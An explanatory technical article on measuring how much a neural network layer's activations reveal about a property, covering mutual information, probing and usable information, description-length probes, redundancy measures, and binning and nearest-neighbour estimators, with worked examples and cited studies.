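# Measuring how much a neural network's activations say about a property, and what redundancy measures mean

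## Entropy, mutual information and a network's hidden layer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers who study trained networks often want to know how much a layer's activations reveal about a property of the input, such as which digit an image shows or how deep a word sits in its sentence's parse tree (the diagram of which words depend on which). Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures this. Some researchers also divide a layer into parts and measure each part as well as the whole. If the values for the parts add up to more than the value for the whole, they call the property redundantly encoded, though whether that name fits depends on what the values measure.

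Let X be the input to a trained network with frozen weights, Z the vector of activations at one layer, and S the property of interest, called the target. Running the network on inputs with known S gives a dataset of pairs (Z, S), and everything below concerns the statistics of such pairs.

A single number for a whole hidden layer is useful because a property can be spread over many of the layer's units, of which there may be hundreds, and checking them one at a time can miss it. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* that everything a network can use is already in its input, so the hidden layers distill the relevant features and make them available to later steps. Computing one number per layer lets researchers follow that process through the network. Mutual information also picks up non-linear dependence, which an ordinary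 correlation coefficient can miss entirely.

### Entropy

The measure starts from uncertainty. If S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s).

Entropy is the average of −log p(s), which is zero for a certain outcome and large for an improbable one. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, preferred the logarithm partly because it matches the intuition that two punched cards store twice as much as one. Two cards have the square of one card's number of states, so the logarithm doubles. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey, and base e gives natural units, or nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

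A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If parse depth takes four values in a dataset, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, its entropy is 1.75 bits. In this case, that is also the average number of yes-or-no questions the best guessing strategy needs to identify the value.

The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty about S that remains after observing Z. It is the entropy of S among cases that share an activation value z, averaged over all z according to how often each occurs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes, has an example equivalent to the following one, which shows why the averaging matters. Two fair coins are tossed, S is 1 if at least one shows heads and 0 otherwise, and Z is the first coin. S is 1 three times out of four, so H(S) is 0.81 bits. If the first coin shows tails, S depends only on the second, and the uncertainty rises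 to 1 bit. If the first coin shows heads, no uncertainty remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so observing Z reduces uncertainty on average, even though it increases uncertainty half the time.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

In the coin example it is 0.31 bits. The definition works for continuous activations too, since only S has to be discrete for these entropies to make sense. An equivalent form compares two distributions directly:

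I(Z;S) = Σ p(z,s) log [ p(z,s) / (p(z) p(s)) ],

with an integral over z in place of the sum when Z is continuous. The numerator describes the real pairs of activation and target, and the denominator describes pairs made by drawing Z and S independently. The result is never negative, it is zero exactly when Z and S are independent, and it is the same whichever of the two variables comes first.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let S be a fair bit, and let Z be a single unit that copies S but flips it with probability 0.1. Then H(S) = 1 bit. Whichever value Z has, S agrees with it with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is

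H(S|Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and I(Z;S) ≈ 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. The second formula gives the same answer. The two agreeing pairs have probability 0.45 each, the two disagreeing pairs 0.05 each, and independence would give every pair 0.25. So the sum is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53. It is worth noticing how far this is from the accuracy. Guessing S from Z succeeds 90% of the time, yet the unit supplies only about half of the available bit.

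The conditional version, I(Z;S|W), is the average information that Z gives about S when a third variable W is already known:

I(Z;S|W) = H(S|W) − H(S|Z,W).

Knowing W can decrease or increase the information Z gives about S. If W is a copy of S, it already determines S, so I(Z;S|W) is zero however informative Z is alone. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give an example of an increase, using two independent fair bits and a third that is 1 when the two differ. Call the first two Z and W and the third S. Z alone gives no information about S, but once W is known, Z determines S, so I(Z;S|W) is 1 bit.

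### Four properties

A layer Z cannot carry more information about S than the total uncertainty about S, so I(Z;S) ≤ H(S), because H(S|Z) cannot be negative. For ten equally frequent classes, the maximum is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits or 2.30 nats. An estimate above H(S) is wrong, so the easiest way to check a published figure is to compare it with H(S).

The chain rule splits the information in two parts of a layer, Z1 and Z2, into what the first gives and what the second adds:

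I(Z1,Z2;S) = I(Z1;S) + I(Z2;S|Z1).

This follows from writing both terms on the right as differences of entropies, because H(S|Z1) then appears once with each sign and cancels. Conditional mutual information is also never negative, so adding units to a group never reduces its information about S. In the noisy-bit example, we can add a second unit that also copies S and flips the copy with probability 0.1, independently of the first. Each unit alone carries 0.53 bits, but together they carry 0.74, so the second adds only 0.21 bits.

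By the data-processing inequality, a layer Z′ that receives all its input through an earlier layer Z can lose information about the target S but cannot add any, so I(Z′;S) ≤ I(Z;S). This follows from expanding I(Z,Z′;S) with the chain rule in both orders. Starting with Z gives I(Z;S), because Z′ adds no information about S once Z is known. Starting with Z′ gives I(Z′;S) plus a non-negative term.

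The condition about the input can fail in modern networks, because a connection that skips a layer can carry information around it. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the vector for one word at a later layer also draws on the vectors of other words. It can therefore hold more about the word's parse depth than the vector at the same position one layer earlier. This is consistent with the inequality, which applies to the earlier layer's vectors for all the words taken together. Even where the condition holds, separate estimates can break the ordering, because the inequality constrains only the true values, as Geiger (2020) explained in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*.

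The same inequality turns a classifier's accuracy into a floor. Its answer depends on the input only through Z, so Z must hold at least as much information about the class as the answer does. With M equally likely classes and an error rate e, Fano's inequality gives

I(Z;S) ≥ log M − h(e) − e log(M − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. (For the noisy bit this comes to 0.53 bits, so there the floor is the exact value.) Geiger used a bound of this kind to catch a bad measurement. A network for recognising handwritten digits had a reported accuracy of 96.93%, and the estimated information about the digit in its last layer was around 1 bit. Fano's inequality puts the true figure at about 3 bits or more. The converse fails: a layer can hold all the information about the class while the rest of the network is unable to get at it.

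Mutual information is unchanged by any invertible re-encoding of the layer. If g is invertible, I(g(Z);S) = I(Z;S), because the data-processing inequality applies both to the step from Z to g(Z) and to the step back. Rescaling the activations or rotating the whole vector therefore makes no difference. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, count this invariance and the measure's meaningful units among its attractions. The invariance applies to the layer as a whole, but a re-encoding that mixes units from Z1 with units from Z2 can change how much information each part carries alone, which matters for redundancy.

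Invariance also has a drawback, since a code that is easy to decode gets the same score as one that is hard to decode. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, constructed pairs of networks whose outputs both determine a two-valued class completely. In each pair, checking whether the output exceeds 1/2 is enough to identify the class for one network, while the other requires a more elaborate rule. The mutual information is the same for both, which is one reason researchers also measure what a probe, a small model trained on frozen activations, can extract.

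### Information about the target and information about the input

I(Z;S) is easily confused with I(Z;X), the information the layer carries about the input as a whole. The literature often plots the two against each other, largely following Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017). *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* treated each layer as a single random variable and plotted its information about the input against its information about the class label. The paper's claim that layers lose information about the input during training set off a long dispute, much of it because I(Z;X) is poorly behaved in ordinary networks.

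An ordinary trained network is deterministic. The input X fixes the activations Z, so no uncertainty about Z remains once X is known, and I(Z;X) equals the entropy of Z. If the inputs and activations are continuous, the range of one activation can be divided into n equally probable bins, for any n. X determines the bin, so X and the bin number share log n of information. I(Z;X) is at least log n for every n, so it is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) contains a proof along these lines. Amjad and Geiger proved the result for almost every choice of weights when the units use common activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU.

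Some networks are exceptions. The plain ReLU function outputs zero for every negative input, so a network built from it can collapse a whole region of inputs to one point. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) describes networks that map different classes to different points, and the information about the input is finite for these networks.

Suppose instead that the N inputs in a dataset are the only possible ones, each with probability 1/N. If no two of them produce the same activations, I(Z;X) equals log N, whatever the network has learned. The network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied had 4,096 possible inputs, so the value is 12 bits, or about 8.3 nats. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves for that network with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged to 8.3 nats. The ups and downs in the original plots could not have been changes in mutual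 information. Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the plots instead tracked how tightly the activations cluster.

Researchers have to change the network to get a meaningful I(Z;X). Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to the output of every hidden unit. Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose activations can take only a few values. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) proved that multiplying activations by continuous random noise keeps I(Z;X) finite for smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. This multiplication is a form of dropout, a training technique, and the proof extended an earlier result for ReLU.

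None of this is needed to keep I(Z;S) finite when the target is discrete, because I(Z;S) can't exceed H(S). (With a continuous target, it would be infinite whenever the layer determines the target exactly.) But it can still be uninformative. As Geiger points out, if every input in a finite dataset has its own activation vector, the vector identifies the input, so I(Z;S) equals I(X;S). If the input also determines the target, both equal H(S). This holds at every such layer and for almost any weights, including random ones. The exact mutual information is then the same for a layer that has learned about parse depth as for one that only keeps its inputs distinct. If a study reports values that differ between layers, the network may really merge some inputs, or the differences may come from the method's limited resolution.

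### One number for a whole distribution

Mutual information depends only on the joint distribution of Z and S, so it is not a property of the network alone or of the network's response to one input. In the noisy-bit example, a pair that agrees contributes log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, and a pair that disagrees contributes log₂ 0.2, or −2.32 bits. The mutual information, 0.53 bits, is the average of these two values weighted by how often each case occurs.

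Mutual information depends on the dataset as well as the unit. If the unit keeps its 10% flip rate but S is 1 in nine out of ten examples, H(S) falls to 0.47 bits and I(Z;S) to 0.21 bits. (The second noisy unit added the same amount earlier, because an observer who has seen the first unit is already 90% sure of S.) Parse depth would behave similarly. Depths vary little in a collection of short sentences, so the ceiling H(S) is low, and a layer would score lower there than on long, nested sentences even if it handled a given word the same way in both. A figure in bits therefore needs H(S) for the same dataset beside it, and a comparison between two networks needs the same inputs for both.

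It also matters whether the dataset is the whole population of interest or only a sample of it. Any dataset of sentences, for example, is only a sample of sentences in general, and the activations may behave differently on the examples used for training. Geiger notes that training and validation data drawn from the same source can give different estimates of a layer's information about the label, and that overfitting can make the validation estimate rise and then fall.

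## Information a layer contains and information a probe can use

The exact mutual information between a layer's activations and a property is the same for every layer that keeps its inputs distinct, whether or not the network has learned anything from training. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this point to language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers commonly train a probe to predict a syntactic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activations of a transformer such as BERT. If the probe does well, they often conclude that the model has learned syntax. Pimentel and colleagues proposed treating probing as an estimate of mutual information, and showed that the conclusion does not follow if probing is treated this way.

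### The invertible-encoding argument

A trained model computes its activations Z from the sentence X alone, so by the data-processing inequality Z cannot hold more about the target S than X does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. If that is right, the activations are an invertible re-encoding of the sentence, which leaves the mutual information unchanged:

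I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

The right-hand side measures how far a sentence determines its own syntax, which depends on the language and not on the model. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

The argument here depends mainly on the assumption that different inputs never produce identical activations. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there are only countably many sentences, while the vectors live in a continuous space, so an exact coincidence has probability zero. They set aside the limited precision of real computers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' final vectors as a smooth function of the network's weights, of a kind that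 is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initialisation almost surely misses the zero-volume set, and gradient descent does not move the weights onto it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Collisions are still possible if the numbers are rounded coarsely or two words have the same embedding.

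The theorem concerns the vector at the last word of the prompt. In a decoder-only model, the vector for an earlier word depends only on the text up to that word, so it can't identify the rest of the sentence. If parse depth depends on later words, that vector holds less about S than the full sentence does. The embedding layer, where the model looks up a vector for each word before mixing in any context, holds even less. But once the vectors for a given word identify everything the model has read so far, the vectors for that word in higher layers hold the same amount of information about S.

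An encrypted copy of a document has exactly as much mutual information with the document's topic as the original has, because decryption recovers the text. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a representation that assigns each sentence its own integer. This representation has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's does, even though it has not learned syntax. A randomly initialised transformer also matches BERT on this measure, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds before training as well as after.

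The argument is sound, and mutual information alone cannot show that a model has learned syntax. There is less agreement about what to do about this. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous account of how easily a probe can extract a property, but did not attempt one. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing.

### Usable information

Mutual information implicitly assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who can break any code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this reader with a restricted one. Choose a family V of probes, each of which takes an activation vector and returns a probability for every value of S. The lowest average uncertainty that the family can reach is

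H_V(S|Z) = min E[−log f(S|Z)], taken over all probes f in V.

(Strictly it is an infimum, because the probes may only approach the best value.) H_V(S) is the same quantity for probes that receive no activations. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

Xu and colleagues require every family V to allow predictions that ignore the input, for example by setting weights to zero, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a numerical target, with Gaussian errors of a certain fixed size, usable information equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

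Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose again that we have two independent fair bits, now the units A and B of one layer, and that S is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Together, A and B carry 1 bit about S. A linear probe adds up weighted activations and converts the total into a probability. Here the best it can do is output 1/2 every time, because S is 1 in half the cases whatever the value of A, and the same is true of B. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero.

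Suppose the next layer uses two ReLU units to compute max(0, A − B) and max(0, B − A). Their sum is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe can now predict S as confidently as we like. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit because the layer has done a computation that the probe could not, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast in videos of digits moving by fixed rules. Mutual information is the same for every pair of frames, so it can't be used to order them. But the researchers could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart from usable information, measured with an image-prediction network as the probe family.

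### What a probe's cross-entropy measures

A probe's training loss is usually its cross-entropy, the average of −log q(S|Z), where q(S|Z) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. Writing p for the true conditional distribution, and multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm, gives

E[−log q(S|Z)] = H(S|Z) + E[log( p(S|Z) / q(S|Z) )].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the probe's predictions, averaged over activations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives

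H(S) − E[−log q(S|Z)] = I(Z;S) − average divergence.

The left-hand side is something researchers can estimate, and it never exceeds the mutual information.

We can check this on the noisy unit that copies a fair bit S and flips it 10% of the time, which carries 0.53 bits. A probe that gives probability 0.9 to the value it reads has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bound is exact. Other probes can make the same guesses with the wrong confidence:

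| Probability the probe gives to the value it reads | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on I(Z;S) (bits) | Average divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.86 |

All four probes have the same accuracy. The last is so overconfident that its bound is negative, which is valid but uninformative.

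The bound uses the probe's average cross-entropy over the data distribution, so researchers have to compute it on examples that the probe did not train on. A probe that has memorised its training labels could have a cross-entropy near zero on the training examples, even if the layer contains little information about the property.

Pimentel and colleagues computed lower bounds on how much information word vectors hold about part of speech in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe on BERT reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 0.39 bits, only 0.16 bits worse than BERT.

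In Turkish, the BERT probe did worse than the fastText probe, at 0.36 bits against 0.23. The true values cannot be in that order if BERT's vector identifies the word, as the argument assumes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of learning the mapping from limited data, which made the divergence larger for BERT. Each score is a lower bound, but the difference between two scores does not bound the difference between the true values.

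The same subtraction also estimates usable information. If the family can reproduce the base rates of S without any input, as linear classifiers with a constant term can, then H_V(S) equals H(S). Usable information is then the mutual information minus the divergence of the best probe in the family. This divergence, which is an error when the subtraction is used to estimate mutual information, is part of the definition of usable information.

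### The choice of probe family

These two readings lead to conflicting choices of probe. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most powerful probe available to estimate mutual information, since a better probe can only tighten the bound. Hewitt and colleagues instead treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how the layer encodes the property, which the researcher must choose for reasons outside the theory.

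For the two bits above, a linear probe extracts no information, while a probe with one hidden layer can extract all of it. Enlarging the family of probes raises usable information towards the mutual information, where the differences between layers disappear. A figure for usable information therefore means little unless the family is stated, and a result for one family may not hold for another. On three datasets, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one kind of neural network, but a different kind could still extract it.

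A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise, and compared the probe's accuracy on these tags with its accuracy on the real ones. Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorisation is part of knowing a language, since people have to memorise words too. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) nevertheless recommends using a control of this kind to choose probes, instead of cross-entropy alone.

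### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both a probe's final quality and the effort needed to achieve it. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob doesn't have her trained probe, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to convey both the compressed labels and the probe.

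Their online code makes her pay indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of labels with no compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on this block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, in blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has the whole dataset. If t is the size of the first block, the total cost is

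L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_i(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where q_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples starts saving bits early. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly, and it ranked the layers in nearly the same way.

They tested both codes on ELMo, an older language model with an embedding layer and two contextual layers. The table gives their results for part of speech, with control tasks for comparison.

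| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Contextual 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Contextual 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. The contextual layers were nearly tied on accuracy, and their accuracy ranking changed with the random seed used to train the probe, but their description lengths remained clearly different across five seeds.

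Code length also distinguishes the randomly initialised layer from a trained one more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices and repeated the part-of-speech test on a larger dataset. Accuracy at the first contextual layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The embeddings alone needed a code of 462 kilobits. Even random mixing of context therefore made the tags easier to predict, though much less than training did.

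Description length still depends on the probe's architecture and the amount of data. As a dataset grows, the bits needed to learn a probe of fixed size become a smaller share of the total, and the measure approaches ordinary cross-entropy. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) adjusts for its datasets' different sizes by dividing the uncompressed code length by the description length.

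### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues noticed a different problem with comparing layers. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for words that are ambiguous out of context. Few words are, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the word embeddings, and subtracting the two scores would suggest that the layer adds nothing. Their remedy is to give the embedding B to both probes, and the layer to only one:

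I_V(Z→S|B) = H_V(S|B) − H_V(S|B,Z).

Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to the embeddings without penalizing it for information it lacks. With linear probes on ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the upper layers, but the portion that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend.

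### Usable information in recent language models

Recent studies of larger models often find that probes predict a property better from each successive layer through the middle of the network, and then stop improving. *AdaptiveK* (2025) used linear probes to predict the complexity of a text from the layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The correlation between predicted and true scores rose from 0.766 at layer 4 to 0.814 at layer 22, then fell to 0.801 at layer 24. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B when predicting the number of tokens the model had yet to write.

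Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured usable information directly in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*. They gave Llama, Mistral and Gemma models questions from CounterFact, a dataset of altered facts, along with a passage that contained the target answer. They then applied the model's own output step to each intermediate layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and recorded the probability it gave to that answer, without training a probe. Usable information rose over a run of layers and then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models, it was generally higher in the middle than at the end.

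The low values in early layers are hard to interpret, because the output step is fitted to the format of the final layer and may misread the others. That mismatch can't explain the fall at the end, and a further test suggests that the fall matters. When Llama2-7B answered from its best intermediate layer instead of its last, its score rose from 54.32 to 70.76. The gain came from questions where the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training (42.53 to 66.47). Where the two agreed, the score dropped from 90.90 to 86.86. The late layers seem to give more weight to stored knowledge than to the passage, which helps or hurts depending on whether the two agree.

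In this study the probe is part of the model, so at least one component of the network can use the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a separately trained probe shows that information is available, not that the network uses it.

### Adding up probe scores for the parts of a layer

Usable information breaks some of the rules that give sums over parts their meaning. The rise from 0 to 1 bit in the two-bit example already violates the data-processing inequality. The chain rule needs more care. Because Hewitt and colleagues define conditional usable information as a difference of two terms, the equation

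I_V(Z1,Z2→S) = I_V(Z1→S) + I_V(Z2→S|Z1)

holds automatically if one family V covers every term, since H_V(S|Z1) cancels. But the last term no longer means what it did for mutual information, where we could fix Z1 at each of its values, measure what Z2 adds, and average. Take the two bits again, with Z1 = A and Z2 = B. Once A is fixed, S is either B or its opposite, and a linear probe fitted to those cases alone recovers the full bit. The average is 1 bit, and A alone gives 0, so the parts sum to 1 bit. A single linear probe on both units gets 0. Understood this way, the chain rule fails.

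The corresponding rule for entropy, H(S,T) = H(T) + H(S|T), does not always hold for restricted probes either. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses this rule to derive the symmetry of mutual information, but usable information is not symmetric. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Studies of redundancy add the information in two parts of a layer and subtract the information in the whole. Call the result the excess, R = I(Z1;S) + I(Z2;S) − I(Z;S). If researchers compute it from probes, each term falls short of the true value by its own average divergence. Writing d1, d2 and d for the shortfalls of the two parts and the whole, the excess they obtain is

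R_V = R − d1 − d2 + d.

The shortfalls can make a real excess measure as 0. Suppose Z1 contains the two bits A and B, and Z2 is an exact copy of Z1. Each part determines S, so the true excess is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Linear probes extract no information about S from either part or from the whole, so the excess computed from them is 0.

Probes can also produce the opposite error, showing redundancy where there is none. Suppose S consists of two independent fair bits, with one bit in each part of the layer. The parts share nothing, and the true excess is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the probes can read only one unit at a time, they get 1 bit from each part and 1 bit from the whole layer, so the measured excess is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Probes used in practice are less limited, but a whole layer has more units than either part, and a probe trained on the same number of examples may well fit it less closely. The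 larger shortfall for the whole layer then looks like redundancy between the parts.

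## How mutual information is estimated from activations

A probe's cross-entropy gives one estimate of the mutual information between a layer Z and a target S. There are several other methods, and all of them start from the same N pairs of activation vector and target value. Mutual information is defined using the probability distribution those pairs come from, which nobody knows for a trained network. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate mutual information without knowing that distribution.

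### Binning and counting

If Z and S each take only a few values, counting is enough. Call each possible value of Z a cell. Let n(b) be the number of examples in cell b, n(s) the number with target s, and n(b,s) the number with both. Replacing each probability in the definition by the observed share gives

Î = Σ [n(b,s)/N] ln [ N n(b,s) / (n(b) n(s)) ].

Activations are real numbers, so researchers first divide the range of each unit into m bins. A cell is one combination of bins, one from each unit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, which covers the whole range of tanh. ReLU has no upper limit, so researchers have to choose one, such as the largest activation during training. They also bin the target if it is continuous rather than a class label.

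Binning discards detail, so by the data-processing inequality a layer's binned activations contain at most as much information about S as the original activations. With unlimited data, the estimate would therefore be either exact or too low. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger point out in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004) that it converges to the true value if the number of examples goes to infinity first and the bin size then goes to zero.

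Limited data make the estimate too high. A layer of 10 units with 30 bins each has 30¹⁰ cells, or about 590 trillion, so nearly every example is likely to have a cell to itself. That cell then appears to determine the example's value of S. If every example is alone in its cell, the formula gives H(S), even when Z and S are independent and the true mutual information is zero.

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, looked for a bin size that gives accurate estimates. He drew samples of 10,000 points from distributions with a known mutual information and grouped them into bins with equal numbers of points. Estimates were too high with small bins and too low with large ones. The best size was about 100 points per bin for one distribution and about 600 for another, although the samples were equally large and the labels equally frequent. Ross concluded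 that a researcher cannot determine which size to use from simple statistics of the data.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, estimated mutual information with 30, 100 and 256 bins on the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had studied. The estimates rose with the number of bins. In a ReLU version of the network with 30 bins, the estimated information about the label increased from one layer to a later one, which the data-processing inequality rules out for the true values. Binning alone caused this violation, because the 4,096 inputs were the whole population and there was no sampling error.

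### Networks with discrete activations

Counting becomes exact if the network itself works with a few discrete values. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that round every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits), evenly spaced between the layer's smallest and largest activations, and pass only the rounded value to the next layer. The arithmetic is the same as for binning, but the rounding discards nothing that later layers could have used. Rounding an ordinary network's activations after training would be the same as binning them.

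Ehrlich and colleagues used four or eight activation levels per unit. Their smallest hidden layers had five units, so eight levels gave 8⁵ = 32,768 possible states. They mostly analysed the training set, which they could treat as a complete population. Counts from a sample, such as the test set, have sampling error even in a discrete network.

Measuring mutual information exactly has drawbacks. Lorenzen and colleagues' networks fitted their data less well with 16 levels per unit, which suggests that coarse bins discard detail an ordinary network needs. With 256 levels, the measure was informative for a digit-recognition network that narrowed to two units, but that network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their mutual information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last.

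### Nearest neighbours

Equal-width bins are too coarse where examples are dense and too fine where examples are sparse. Nearest-neighbour methods adapt to the data by measuring the distance from each example to its kth nearest neighbour. This distance is short in dense regions.

Consider the entropy of a continuous variable, −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz. This is the average of −ln p(z), so an estimate of ln p at each example is all we need. Draw a ball around example i that just reaches its kth neighbour, and let εᵢ be the diameter of the ball. The probability inside the ball is unknown, but the average of its logarithm over all possible samples is the same for every smooth distribution:

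E[ln Pᵢ] = ψ(k) − ψ(N).

Here ψ is the digamma function. For whole numbers it starts at ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and follows the rule ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, so it is close to ln n when n is large. If the density is constant inside the ball, Pᵢ equals the density times the volume, c εᵢᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions and c is the volume of a ball of diameter 1. Solving for the density and averaging gives

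ĥ(Z) = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln c + (d/N) Σ ln εᵢ.

For a continuous target, we could estimate the entropies of Z, S and the pair in this way, and compute I(Z;S) = h(Z) + h(S) − h(Z,S). But the kth neighbour is further away in the joint space than in Z or S alone, so the assumption of constant density is less accurate for the pair, and the errors in the three entropy estimates don't cancel.

Kraskov and colleagues keep the distance fixed and let the number of neighbours vary instead:

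1. For each example, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour in the joint space. The distance between two examples is the larger of their distance in Z and their distance in S.
2. Count the other examples that are closer than this in Z alone (n_Z) and in S alone (n_S).
3. Average over all the examples:

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_Z + 1) + ψ(n_S + 1)⟩.

The volumes and distances cancel, leaving only counts. If Z and S are strongly related, examples that are close in one tend to be close in the other, so both counts are small and the estimate is large.

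Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k between 2 and 4. A larger k reduces random error but widens the region over which the density has to be constant. For testing only whether Z and S are independent, they suggest a k as large as N/2, because their estimates for independent variables were zero, within random error, for every distribution they tried. They conjectured that this always holds but had no proof. They also describe a second version, which measures distances in Z and S separately and has smaller systematic errors in high dimensions.

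Rescaling a variable changes the distances between examples but not the mutual information, so researchers can rescale variables, for example to unit variance, before looking for neighbours. When the dependence is very strong, the constant-density assumption fails even after rescaling, because the examples lie close to a thin surface that fills little of the region around each point. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) includes a drawing that contrasts such a case with evenly spread points.

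### Discrete labels and repeated activations

Most targets in work on neural networks are discrete, and the method has to change for them. All the examples with the same label are at distance zero from each other in S, so the kth nearest neighbour in S has no useful meaning. Ross looks for neighbours only in the activations:

1. For each example, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the examples with the same label.
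2. Count the neighbours within that distance whatever their label, including the kth neighbour itself. Call this number m.
3. With N_s as the number of examples that share the label, average over all the examples:

Î = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(N_s) + ψ(m)⟩.

Suppose we have 1,000 examples, 500 with each of two labels, and k is 3. If the three nearest neighbours of an example all share its label, then m = 3 and the example contributes ψ(1000) − ψ(500), or 0.69 nats, which is the entropy of the label. If the third neighbour with the same label is the sixth nearest overall, then m = 6 and the contribution is −0.09 nats. Half of these six neighbours share the example's label, the same proportion as in the whole dataset, so the activations carry almost no information about the label here.

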